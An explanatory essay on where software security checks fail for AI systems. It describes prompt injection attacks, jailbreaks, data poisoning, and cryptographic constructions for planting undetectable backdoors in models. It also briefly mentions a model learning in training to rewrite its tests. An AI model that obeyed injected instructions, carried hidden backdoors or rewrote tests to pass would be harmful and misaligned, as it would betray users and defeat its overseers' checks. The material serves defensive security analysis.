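# When software security practices mislead about the risks of AI systems

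## What software security checks assume, and how a trained model differs

Software security is the work of finding and fixing flaws that would let someone read, alter or disrupt what a computer system should protect. Over several decades, its practitioners have settled on a handful of routine checks, which organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems now run on those systems too. The four most important are public lists of known vulnerabilities, static analysis of source code, penetration tests, and software bills of materials. These checks suit the large part of any AI system that is ordinary software. The rest is a trained model, which the checks were not designed for. Its behaviour depends on numbers set by a training process rather than written by a programmer.

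A check can therefore find no flaws either because the system is sound or because the check doesn't cover the part that is flawed. Telling which requires knowing what each check covers.

### The four practices

The public list of known vulnerabilities is called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and each entry in it is also called a CVE. Software suppliers write many of the entries, and research groups and national response teams write others, all under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). Entries are based on evidence that someone could exploit a weakness in a product and so harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each entry has a unique identifier. It must name an affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, preferably in terms from the CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a catalogue of types of weakness, and it should name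 the versions in which the supplier has fixed the problem. When a report seems to contain several flaws, the main test for counting them is whether a developer could fix each one independently. Defenders then compare the list with the product versions they run, usually with a scanner.

An entry from May 2026 shows the system working as intended. It concerns a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machines. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, names the two source files that contain the flaw. An attacker sends the server a model file that declares more data than it holds, and while converting the file the server reads past the end of its memory buffer. The leaked memory may include passwords for other services, confidential instructions to the model and other users' conversations. All versions before 0.17.1 have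 the flaw, and GitLab's database of security advisories lists upgrading as the remedy. A malicious model file triggers the flaw, but the flaw has nothing to do with what any model has learned, and the upgrade doesn't change any model.

Finding no CVE entry for a product is weaker evidence of its security than it looks. The list covers only publicly disclosed flaws, and under its rules a product that was never publicly available should not get an entry, which would exclude a model that a bank trained for its own staff. A scanner can also miss a flaw that is on the list if it matches on product data that the entry lacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adds this data, along with severity scores, to CVE entries in the US National Vulnerability Database, which security teams rely on. According to its statement in Computer Weekly (2026), NIST completed nearly 42,000 entries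 in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but it still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has put certain groups of entries first, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit. The others stay in the database as "Not Scheduled", which means that NIST does not automatically add the scores and product data (SiliconANGLE, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that its unfinished backlog from before 1 March would go into the same category.

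Static analysis (often SAST, for static application security testing) means searching source code for security flaws without running it. An analyser checks the code against rules that describe dangerous patterns and lists the suspect lines. A typical flaw occurs when a web application pastes whatever a visitor types into a form into a database query, which lets the visitor run database commands. The analyser can follow the value from the form to the query and flag the line. This method assumes that the flaw is in the text of the program.

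Many AI weaknesses cannot be found by reading source code. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the attack surface of an AI agent, a model that can take actions through other programs, into infrastructure, tools, agent behaviour and the model itself. Reading the code can expose a flaw in a tool, but it generally will not show that a user can talk the agent into disclosing its confidential instructions. Finding that out requires someone to try it. "One cannot write a regular expression that decides whether a model is jailbroken", they write, meaning that no search pattern for text can determine whether somebody has talked a model out of its safety training. Yang and colleagues work at Tencent and are presenting their own scanning tool, so their case for dividing up the work this way is also a case for their product, though their point about jailbreaks is hard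 to dispute.

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on a system to find exploitable flaws. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides the work into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During discovery, testers scan the target and compare what they find with vulnerability databases and their own knowledge. During the attack, they try to exploit each suspected flaw to confirm it. NIST lists eight kinds of flaw that account for most successful exploits, including insecure settings, buffer overflows, poor input checking and wrong file permissions. All eight are in code or configuration. NIST also notes that tests often have a narrow scope because time is short, whereas real attackers can take as long as they need.

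A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and seventeen partner agencies set out the current baseline in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026). For each component, the list gives the producer, name, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the executable file. An SBOM does not find flaws by itself, but when someone reports a flaw in a library, a firm can look up in minutes whether it uses that library. CISA and its partners also say that if the SBOM does not list the flawed component, the recipient should be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them.

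That rule makes sense for libraries, but an SBOM may leave out non-code files. A file of model weights consists of numbers, so on a natural reading an SBOM can omit it and still meet the minimum. CISA and its partners acknowledge that AI systems may need extra information, but leave that to separate guidance.

All four practices assume much the same kind of flaw. It has a location, such as a source file or a setting. It affects some versions of a product and not others, a tester can reproduce it with a known trigger, and a patch exists or soon will. The Ollama flaw has all of these features. These are working expectations more than strict requirements (the CVE Program tells its members to assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available), but the routine of matching versions, applying patches and scanning again makes little sense without them.

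Even the conventional code around a model can break what security checks assume. Yang and colleagues point out that AI projects often number their releases irregularly. One popular program for running models uses build numbers such as b7824, and others ship development snapshots or a "latest" tag that moves from release to release. A scanner that expects ordinary version numbers may stop with an error, or it may silently misjudge whether the installed copy has a known vulnerability. The silent failure is worse because nobody knows to look for it.

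### The parts of an AI system

A deployed AI system typically has six kinds of parts. The code, along with the libraries it depends on, loads and serves the model. The weights are numbers that determine how the model responds to an input, and the training data is what was used to set them. Prompts are the developer's instructions for steering the model, plus whatever users type. Retrieved documents are web pages, emails or records that the system fetches and gives the model as it works. Tools are programs the model can call, for instance to search files or send a message.

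The code that runs a model does much the same arithmetic for any model. It combines the input with the weights, layer after layer, and turns the result into text. Replacing one weights file with another of the same shape may completely change the system's behaviour without any change to the code, so a static analyser would report the same findings before and after. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft similarly points out that an AI system's SBOM may contain nothing about training data, pre-trained models, weights or configuration.

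The table sets the six parts against the four practices as people usually carry them out.

| Part | CVE list | Static analysis | Penetration test | SBOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and libraries | Known flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Disputed | No | Access only | Optional |
| Training data | No | No | Access only | Optional |
| Prompts | Disputed | Only as text in the code | If in scope | Optional |
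| Retrieved documents | No | No | Access only | No |
| Tools | Known flaws | Their code | Yes | Their code |

"Access only" means that a tester may discover that an outsider can read or replace the file, but won't learn how its contents affect the model. Testing that also probes the model's own answers for harmful or unintended behaviour is usually called red teaming. "Disputed" marks the cells where specialists disagree about whether the flaw is a vulnerability. The CVE rules forbid members from deciding that question solely on the basis that the technology is AI. Model file scanners, which check a stored model for malicious code before anyone loads it, fill part of the gap in the row for weights, but how much they fill has to be measured.

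The top row matters as much as the gaps below it, because the code around a model is ordinary software and still needs the old checks. Ollama's flaw could expose users' conversations even when the model itself behaved well. Yang and colleagues describe similarly ordinary exposures. Some model servers have no password, which lets strangers use expensive computing power and in some cases run their own code. Some configuration files, including the keys in them, are readable by anyone on the web. NIST had already put insecure settings first on its list in 2008. Yang and colleagues say that standard web scanners miss many of these problems because the scanners' signatures describe other products and flaws. Their remedy at this layer is the same method with new rules, more than 1,400 of them, covering vulnerabilities in over 75 AI components.

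### Four ways for a model to go wrong

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose a company trains its spam filter on messages users marked as wanted or unwanted. A spammer with enough accounts could mark his own advertisements as wanted, and the next version of the filter would let them through.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code but omit the password check whenever a certain project name appears in the file. An attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, or by changing the weights directly if they have access to them.

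In prompt injection, an attacker puts text in material a model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. This requires no access to the training or the weights. An assistant that summarises e-mail might open a message containing an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest invoices to an outside address, and follow it. In a variant that Yang and colleagues describe, the attacker hides the instruction in the description of a tool, which the model has to read to learn what the tool does. Prompt injection resembles the database attack above in more than name, but a programmer can mark where a database command ends and the visitor's data begins, while a language model receives instructions and data as one run of text.

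Emergent behaviour results from training, though nobody programmed or intended it. For example, a model rewarded in training when its code passes a set of tests may learn to rewrite the tests. No attacker is involved, and every line of the training program may do what its author meant.

These problems don't fit the assumptions behind the four practices. Nobody can point to the line of code that contains a backdoor, and perhaps only the attacker knows its trigger. A filter that blocks one wording of an injected instruction leaves countless others. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concluded some years ago that patches for machine-learning flaws often work only in part, and that they cost money or reduce performance. It also found that such flaws are often harder to identify precisely than ordinary ones, because data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a model.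 CSET noted that a flaw might exist in one user's customised model and not in another built on the same base, so "affected version" means little. It also judged that attacks on such systems were brittle and often failed in practice, but at that time an attack might have had to survive changes in lighting or a noisy sensor, which an instruction hidden in an e-mail does not.

### What a clean result is worth

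How much safer should a clean result make anyone feel? Three numbers settle it. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the system has the flaw in question. Let s be the check's sensitivity, the chance that it raises an alarm when the flaw is present, and c its specificity, the chance that it comes back clean when the flaw is absent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

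chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]

The top line is the share of all systems that have the flaw but still pass, and the bottom line is the share of all systems that pass, with or without the flaw.

If 100 of 1,000 systems have the flaw, p is 10%, and if the check never raises a false alarm, c is 1. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the check catches 90 of the 100 flawed systems. The other 10 pass along with the 900 sound ones, so a system that passes has a 10 in 910 chance of having the flaw, or about 1.1%. At a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance is about 5.3%. At a sensitivity of 0, all 1,000 systems pass and the chance is 10%, the same as before the check.

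False confidence is the belief that a system is safe, based on a clean result from a check that could not have detected the risk in question. With these numbers, it means believing 1.1% when the right figure is 10%. The result itself is accurate. A false alarm rate of zero makes a tool pleasant to use but does not prevent this mistake.

A security check's sensitivity depends on the flaw it is meant to find. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares testing to a visit to the doctor to look for high blood pressure or cholesterol. The comparison extends further than the page takes it, since a normal blood pressure reading is no evidence about a broken wrist. Similarly, one scan of one system may have a sensitivity of 0.9 for a known flaw in a library and 0 for a backdoor in the weights. A report that a scan was clean is therefore incomplete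 unless it includes what the scan was looking for.

A tool that flags 20% of systems at random will also flag 20% of the flawed ones, so its sensitivity is 0.2 and its specificity is 0.8. With those values, the formula again gives 10%. A check is worthless for a given flaw when it raises the alarm equally often whether or not the flaw is present. For a check with no false alarms, that means a sensitivity of zero.

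In practice p is usually a guess, and for many AI flaws nobody has a good figure for s either. The formula still helps, because a clean result multiplies the odds of a flaw by (1 − s)/c, whatever p was. A check with s = 0.9 and c = 1 cuts the odds to a tenth. A check with s = 0 and c = 1 leaves them unchanged, and so do more checks like it. NIST advised organisations in 2008 to combine techniques because no single one gives a complete picture. For a backdoor in the weights, that advice helps only if at least one of the techniques can detect such a backdoor.

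## Whether an AI flaw fits the definition of a software vulnerability

Specialists disagree about whether a flaw in a model's weights, or in its handling of prompts, can be a vulnerability and so receive a CVE identifier. The answer matters because, under US government rules, federal agencies must patch known vulnerabilities. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2020) that "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which takes only flaws with a CVE identifier. Commercial scanners look up the same identifiers. A flaw without one can therefore be well known among researchers while no security team is responsible for dealing with it.

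### Flaws in algorithms and flaws in models

In a thought experiment, Spring and colleagues, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, asked what would have to change if machine learning flaws were to receive CVE identifiers. They defined a vulnerability broadly, as any conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. They distinguished four levels at which a vulnerability can occur.

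A configuration vulnerability belongs to one installation, such as a Linux machine whose administrator has left a system directory open for any user to change. The software is sound, so the administrator fixes the problem by correcting the setting. An implementation vulnerability is in the code of a particular product, and the supplier fixes it with a new version. Most CVE entries, including the one for the Ollama flaw, are of this kind. A protocol vulnerability is in an agreed method of communication, such as Bluetooth, so every product that follows the protocol has it. An algorithm vulnerability is in a mathematical procedure, so everything that relies on it has the flaw.

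Algorithm flaws are very rare on the CVE list, but CVE-2004-2761 covers one in MD5, an algorithm for computing hashes. Many uses of MD5 depended on nobody being able to produce two files with the same hash, and by 2008 attackers could produce such files in practice. No patch makes MD5 safe, so its users have to switch to another algorithm. The list can evidently include a flaw that isn't in any one product's code and that no supplier can repair.

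In March 2020 CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities and is part of the same institute, published a note on a comparable flaw in machine learning. It concerns neural networks that classify inputs and that developers train by gradient descent, the standard method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. An attacker can slightly alter an input so that such a network gives it a different label of the attacker's choice. The change can't be arbitrarily small, because a network's scores change gradually with its input, but it can be too small for a person to notice.

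Researchers had already made speech recognisers transcribe recordings as text the researchers chose, and had used stickers on the road to make a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. The best-tested defence is to include altered inputs in the training data, which makes attacks harder but doesn't rule them out. CERT/CC notified no suppliers because the flaw wasn't specific to any one product, and it published the note under its own numbering, without a CVE identifier.

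Spring and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the note, checked whether the flaw deserved a CVE entry under the rules of the time. Those rules recommended an entry for anything that violated a product's security policy. Few classifiers come with a written policy, but an acceptable error rate could serve as one, and an attacker can push errors above that rate by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. The rules also covered flaws in shared methods. A method with no safe use got a single entry; otherwise, each product that used the method unsafely got its own. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to handle fractions, has caused vulnerabilities, but programmers know how to use it safely. Nobody knew a safe way to train a classifier by gradient descent, so under a literal reading of the rules that flaw should have had a single entry, as MD5 did.

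Several analysts at CERT/CC were unconvinced and thought the flaw belonged in the CWE catalogue of weakness types. They objected that nobody owns gradient descent, whereas a standards body maintains the MD5 specification, and that attackers can't supply input to every model. They also pointed out that many organisations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which nobody could do in this case. That last objection is about how organisations use the CVE list and has no bearing on whether the flaw meets the definition. Spring and colleagues made no recommendation either way.

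Severity was also hard to score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw out of 10 by its reasonable worst case, and one entry for gradient descent would have to cover both a photo-sorting app and a self-driving car. The flaw scored 10.0, and Spring and colleagues suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

The identifier could instead go to a trained model, or "model object". This is closer to existing practice, since a published model has a version and may stay in use for years. Spring and colleagues give the example of a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known person detectors. An entry for those detectors could give specific advice, such as using infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to wear than a printed one, while an entry for gradient descent could give only general advice. Apple may already have set a precedent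 with CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in its Face ID software that it fixed by improving the machine learning models. But Spring and colleagues believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If so, every model would have an open entry from the day of its release.

They also foresaw that entries of either kind might have no effect, because suppliers rarely disclose which algorithm or model a product contains, so a scanner would have nothing to match the entry against. Adding hundreds of machine learning flaws to the list would make it look more complete, but scans would still detect none of them.

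### The rules in 2026

The CVE Program has since rewritten its rules, and the current version took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules still assign a single entry to a method that has no safe use, and they cite MD5 as an example of how advances in computing can turn an accepted design into a vulnerability. Members may not base their decisions on the type of technology alone, so the rules neither exempt AI models nor set a lower bar for them.

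Some provisions written for other products matter a good deal for models. If someone bypasses an inherently imperfect detection or protection technique, members should generally not count this as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. They may count a product that someone has modified to be malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor. If they can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, they should lean towards assigning an identifier so that people can discuss the issue under a common name.

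That leaves a lot to judgement, and the program set up an AI working group to give members guidance. In its report on a workshop in October 2024, the CVE Program (2024) recorded the group's early view that a poor response from a language model, such as insecure code, does not merit an identifier, but a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy might. The group noted that model providers are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate, which makes it hard to tell when a model has violated a policy.

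Agreement came slowly. The group prepared a survey on which AI flaws deserve an identifier, and one board member warned that outside organisations might settle the question first (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, December 2024). A month later, the survey had produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2025). By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook that focused on prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. It told the board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

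### Should models be on the list at all?

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the fullest argument for keeping models off the CVE list. NVIDIA is a chipmaker that also publishes AI software and models. It argues that a model is a file of numbers that does nothing until a framework loads it, and that most proposals for a model CVE actually describe a flaw in the surrounding software, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property that models have in general, such as a tendency to memorise training data.

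NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function, inference, in a way that violates a security property, and whether the issue is unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is no in almost every case. In its view, if an attacker copies a model by sending it thousands of queries, the application should have limited the queries. If a jailbreak works, the model has still applied its weights as trained, and the application should have detected the attempt or restricted its effects. If code hidden in a model file runs when the file is loaded, the flaw is in the framework.

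NVIDIA allows one exception, for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned with a backdoor. The backdoor is reproducible and belongs to a particular file that people can track, so it may deserve an identifier, although NVIDIA thinks checking where the file came from will often work better.

NVIDIA is surely right that a CVE entry saying that a particular model can be jailbroken wouldn't help defenders, since every model can be. But the CVE rules don't require a flaw to be unique to one product, as the entry for MD5 shows. The argument that a jailbroken model is performing its intended function is harder to defend, because a processor that runs an attacker's code after a buffer overflow is also working as designed. Whether a flaw is a vulnerability depends on whether somebody was relying on the component to protect something. For example, a face-recognition lock that opens for the wrong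 person has failed, even if its neural network ran correctly.

If the CVE Program adopted NVIDIA's rule, a search of the CVE list would find almost nothing about models, however flawed they were. A clean scan could then mislead anyone who didn't know this.

Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Mind the Gap*, are more worried about the result. They see a growing disconnect between established vulnerability disclosure and AI security, at a time when attackers have already exploited deployed AI systems. Their examples include malicious software packages that AI projects depend on and malware detectors that attackers have bypassed. Older practices already address malicious packages, so the detectors illustrate the gap better. An attacker who bypasses a detector exploits a classifier's mistakes, which NVIDIA would leave to the application. The CVE Program would probably exclude the case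 as a bypass of an inherently imperfect detector, so the failure of a security product may never reach the list that security teams work from.

On the other side, participants at a 2025 government summit on software supply chains argued that systems built on language models are still software. *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, a page MITRE added to its CWE catalogue in April 2026, gives them some support. MITRE says that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities involve weaknesses that occur in most kinds of software. It also says that the catalogue describes weaknesses by their insecure behaviour, whether that comes from design, code, configuration or data. On that approach, something a model has learned can be a weakness.

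Both sides have a point, partly because they are answering different questions. Classifying an AI system as software is a good reason to apply existing software checks to it. But a particular flaw may still have no fix, and the CVE process depends on there being one.

### Three flaws under the rules

Suppose a user talks a chatbot into explaining how to pick a lock, a request its developer trained it to refuse. Nobody has gained access to anything, and the CVE Program advises members not to count behaviour that has no security impact as a vulnerability. The provision on imperfect protections also suggests that this isn't one, since safety training is a very clear example of such a protection. The supplier normally has the first chance to assign an identifier, and OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy, asking people to report them through other channels.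 If a supplier refuses to assign an identifier and the flaw is public, a more senior organisation in the program must make its own decision, but in this case it would probably refuse too.

The answer changes if the same trick makes a shop's assistant show one customer another customer's orders. This harms confidentiality and violates a policy every customer takes for granted. The entry would naturally be for the assistant, because its developer gave the model access to all the orders. The flaw might still not get an identifier, because suppliers often treat flaws in their hosted services differently. OpenAI, for example, generally does not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers.

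Now suppose someone publishes an altered copy of a popular coding model, with a backdoor that makes it omit password checks. The rules and NVIDIA's exception both allow an entry for this. A hash identifies the altered file, and the remedy is to replace it with a clean copy. But if the original developer poisoned the model before its first release, nobody has modified a product, so the provision on modified products doesn't clearly apply. If a company has trained the altered copy further on its own data, the new file has a different hash and may or may not still have the backdoor. The main obstacle is that members need reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists, so they can't create an entry until somebody finds the backdoor.

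The easiest case is an unsafe file loader. Many AI projects have stored models in pickle, a Python file format that can include commands to run while the file loads. A program that opens a stranger's pickle file without restrictions lets the stranger run commands on the machine. Pickle can be used safely by loading only files from a trusted source, so under the rule on shared methods, each program that loads untrusted files unsafely gets its own entry. The program's supplier can fix the flaw by switching to a format that can hold only numbers.

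The malicious file gets no CVE entry because the CVE Program does not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A clean CVE scan can therefore be good evidence that a framework has no known unsafe loader, but it doesn't show whether the files people load with it are safe.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

NVIDIA supports its position with an analogy to SQL injection, the web-form attack that static analysers look for (SQL is the standard database query language). In that attack, the database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application that passed it the attacker's text. NVIDIA thinks that attacks on models follow the same pattern. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous, and reports that many security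 professionals with web application experience assume the two are alike.

Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting a customer's name into a query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

A visitor types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name, and the query becomes:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The database reads the visitor's first quotation mark as the end of the name and the text after it as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the condition is true for every row, and the visitor receives everybody's orders.

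Parameterised queries prevent this. The program first sends the database the query with a placeholder, `WHERE customer = ?`, and the database works out the structure of the command from that text alone. The program then sends the name separately, and the database compares it with the names in the table. If the visitor enters the same text as before, the database looks for a customer whose name is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. The defence does not need to recognise an attack, because the database has already fixed the command's structure when the visitor's text arrives.

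A language model has no stage that fixes which parts of its input are commands and treats the rest as values. In David C's example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. The tool joins the recruiter's instruction and the application into one text, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer, the model combines information from all the tokens it has read so far, and at the end it computes which token is most likely to come next.

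Developers can put markers around the application, even special tokens that applicants can't type and so can't forge, but a marker is still only another input to the model's calculation. The model has learned in training to give less weight to instructions that follow the marker, though it may not always do so. David C says the same about training models to put the developer's instructions first and about tools that try to detect injected text. These measures lower the success rate of attacks, and David C recommends some of them but warns against any product that claims to stop prompt injection.

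The task itself creates a further difficulty. A customer's name in a query is only supposed to match or not match a row, whereas a job application is supposed to influence the score, and in ways that nobody can list beforehand. "I would be an excellent choice for this post" is ordinary persuasion and "rate this candidate as excellent" is an attack, but no grammatical rule separates the two.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has. The argument is based on how current language models work, so it might not apply to a different design. For now, David C recommends thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary one, but with a language model they should assume that some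 of the confusion will remain. A system that can't tolerate that may be a poor use of a language model. SQL injection became widespread because websites adopted databases before most developers had learned the defence, and attacks peaked only around 2010. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

The CWE catalogue reflects both sides of this dispute. Its page on AI lists four entries. CWE-1039 covers inputs altered to fool a recognition system, CWE-1426 covers poor checking of a generative model's output, and CWE-1434 covers insecure settings for running a model. The fourth, CWE-1427, covers prompt injection. Its title is "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and MITRE has placed it under command injection, as CIRCL's *CWE 1427* shows. The title and placement suggest that a developer could have neutralised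 the input but failed to. Yet according to the entry's description, a model often cannot distinguish the malicious parts of its prompt from the rest. MITRE acknowledges that attacks in AI are still difficult to separate from the underlying weaknesses.

Individual cases can nevertheless fit the CVE list well. GCVE's *CWE 1427* links the weakness to CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private discussion. The entry has the usual form, with a range of affected versions and three releases that fix the flaw. Microsoft also assigned an identifier to EchoLeak, a prompt injection attack on its Copilot assistant. Fixing a flaw of this kind can close one route to private data without making any model better at telling data from instructions, so an organisation that has installed the fix may still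 be exposed to other prompt injection attacks.

### Designs that limit the damage

If nobody can make the model reliable, engineers can still limit what it can do. David C recommends this, and agrees with NVIDIA that the defence belongs in the application. The post repeats a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than a person has while it is processing that person's text. For example, an assistant reading e-mail from strangers should be unable to do anything its owner would not let a stranger do.

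The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the latest invoice in her inbox and forward it to her accountant. The first model sees only her request and writes a short script that finds the invoice, extracts its number, and sends the invoice to the accountant's address. The second model reads the e-mail and extracts the number, but it cannot call any tools. The ordinary program runs the script, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a security policy before carrying it out. A policy might allow the assistant to send invoices only to addresses that the user has supplied.

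If the e-mail contains hidden text telling the assistant to send all invoices to an outsider, the first model never reads it. The second model does and may well be misled, but it can only return a wrong invoice number. The script has no step for sending anything to the outsider, and the policy would block one. CaMeL fixes the sequence of actions before any untrusted text arrives, which protects the whole system in the way a parameterised query protects a database. David C's point about the model itself still holds, because the engineers have built the missing boundary outside the model.

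The design limits this protection. A wrong invoice number may still cost somebody money. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that permits too much will let an attack through. If the user asks the assistant to do whatever an e-mail requests, the first model can't plan the steps without knowing what the e-mail contains. The recruiter's tool gains very little, because the attacker there wants a higher score, which the tool can give without taking a forbidden action, since its job is to produce scores.

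Simpler designs give up more flexibility. An application can let the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never show it the results, so outside text can't get back into the prompt. That would suit a help desk that routes requests to departments, but not an assistant that has to read documents. A later paper, "Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections", describes several such designs and when each is suitable.

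All of these designs are easier to check because the program that runs the script and enforces the policies is ordinary code. A static analyser can search it for flaws, a penetration tester can try to get around the policies, and a mistake in it could get a CVE entry and a patch. If those checks found no problems, that would be real evidence that a confused model can't send the invoices to a stranger, although the checks don't measure how easily the model becomes confused.

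## Proofs about what inspecting a model can and cannot reveal

A company that gets a trained model from someone else can examine it by sending it inputs and looking at the answers (query access) or by reading the weights. For most AI flaws, nobody knows how likely such an examination is to find them. For some backdoors, however, cryptographers have proved a limit on what it can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily measure the model's accuracy on past applications. But the firm may have built the model so that anyone with a secret key can change a few insignificant digits of an application and have it approved. Ordinary applications almost never contain the right digits by chance, so the accuracy test won't reveal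 the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every efficient check must then flag both models about equally often. In the earlier notation, 1 − s is about equal to c, so a clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by about one, and the bank should be about as worried after the inspection as before it.

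### Inspectors who can only ask questions

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The dishonest firm adds a component to the model that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the model and outputs whatever answer the message specifies. Otherwise, as with practically every ordinary input, it leaves the model's output unchanged.

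The bank could detect the backdoor by querying the model only if it could forge a signature. If secure signature schemes exist, no efficient inspector with query access can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. Making more queries hardly helps. In a simpler version of the construction, the backdoor activates only if the input matches a secret string of bits. If the string is 100 bits long, an inspector who tried a billion inputs a second for a century would have about a 1 in 400 billion chance of activating it.

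Reading the weights is more useful here, because a classifier wouldn't normally contain a signature checker. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) consider the checker easy to discover. An inspector who found it still couldn't trigger the backdoor, since the public key doesn't reveal the secret one, but could reject the model.

### Inspectors who can read the weights

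The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. The main result concerns networks that use random Fourier features. Such a network has one hidden layer, in which each unit has random weights g and a random shift b. For an input x, the unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g·x is the sum of each input number times its weight. Training does not change g or b, and only sets how much each unit counts towards the final yes or no.

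The firm picks a secret key k, which is a small change to a few of the input numbers. It then draws the random weights so that g·k is always very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −3.5. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, and this reverses its sign:

cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every unit now votes the opposite way, so the decision flips unless it was extremely close to begin with.

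Anyone who knew k could quickly confirm the backdoor by computing g·k for each unit. Without k, the weights look like random draws. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an efficient method for telling the two apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They assume that at least one of two such problems, both of which involve finding or estimating very short distances in an arbitrary lattice, is too hard even for a quantum computer. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. If the assumption is false, the proof guarantees nothing. A similar construction for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative value, relies instead on how hard it is to detect a faint pattern in a few unknown coordinates of random data.

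The firm can run the exact training program the bank asked for, on the data the bank supplied, and tamper only with the random numbers, so a complete record of the training data would look normal. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a cryptographic proof that the firm used them, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. This also helps only a bank that already knows how to train the model and lacks only the computing power.

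In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implemented the construction with ordinary numerical libraries. Their statistical tests detected no difference between the backdoored models and clean ones, but they did not try to reproduce the proof that detection is hard.

### Why code is easier to check than weights

Static analysis of code also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. Static analysers get around this by checking a stricter and simpler rule, such as that text from a web form must never reach a database query except through a placeholder. The analyser will flag some harmless programs, but programmers can rewrite these until they pass.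 Such rules are possible because instructions have fixed meanings and the dangerous operation has a name that the analyser can search for.

A single weight, such as −0.37, has no fixed meaning. Its effect depends on the other weights, and very different sets of weights can produce the same answers. Nobody chose the number for a stated purpose, so an inspector has no purpose to check it against. The signature backdoor at least leaves an odd structure to look for. In the random-feature network, almost the only thing an inspector could check about the hidden layer is whether its weights look random, and the backdoored weights pass every efficient test of randomness.

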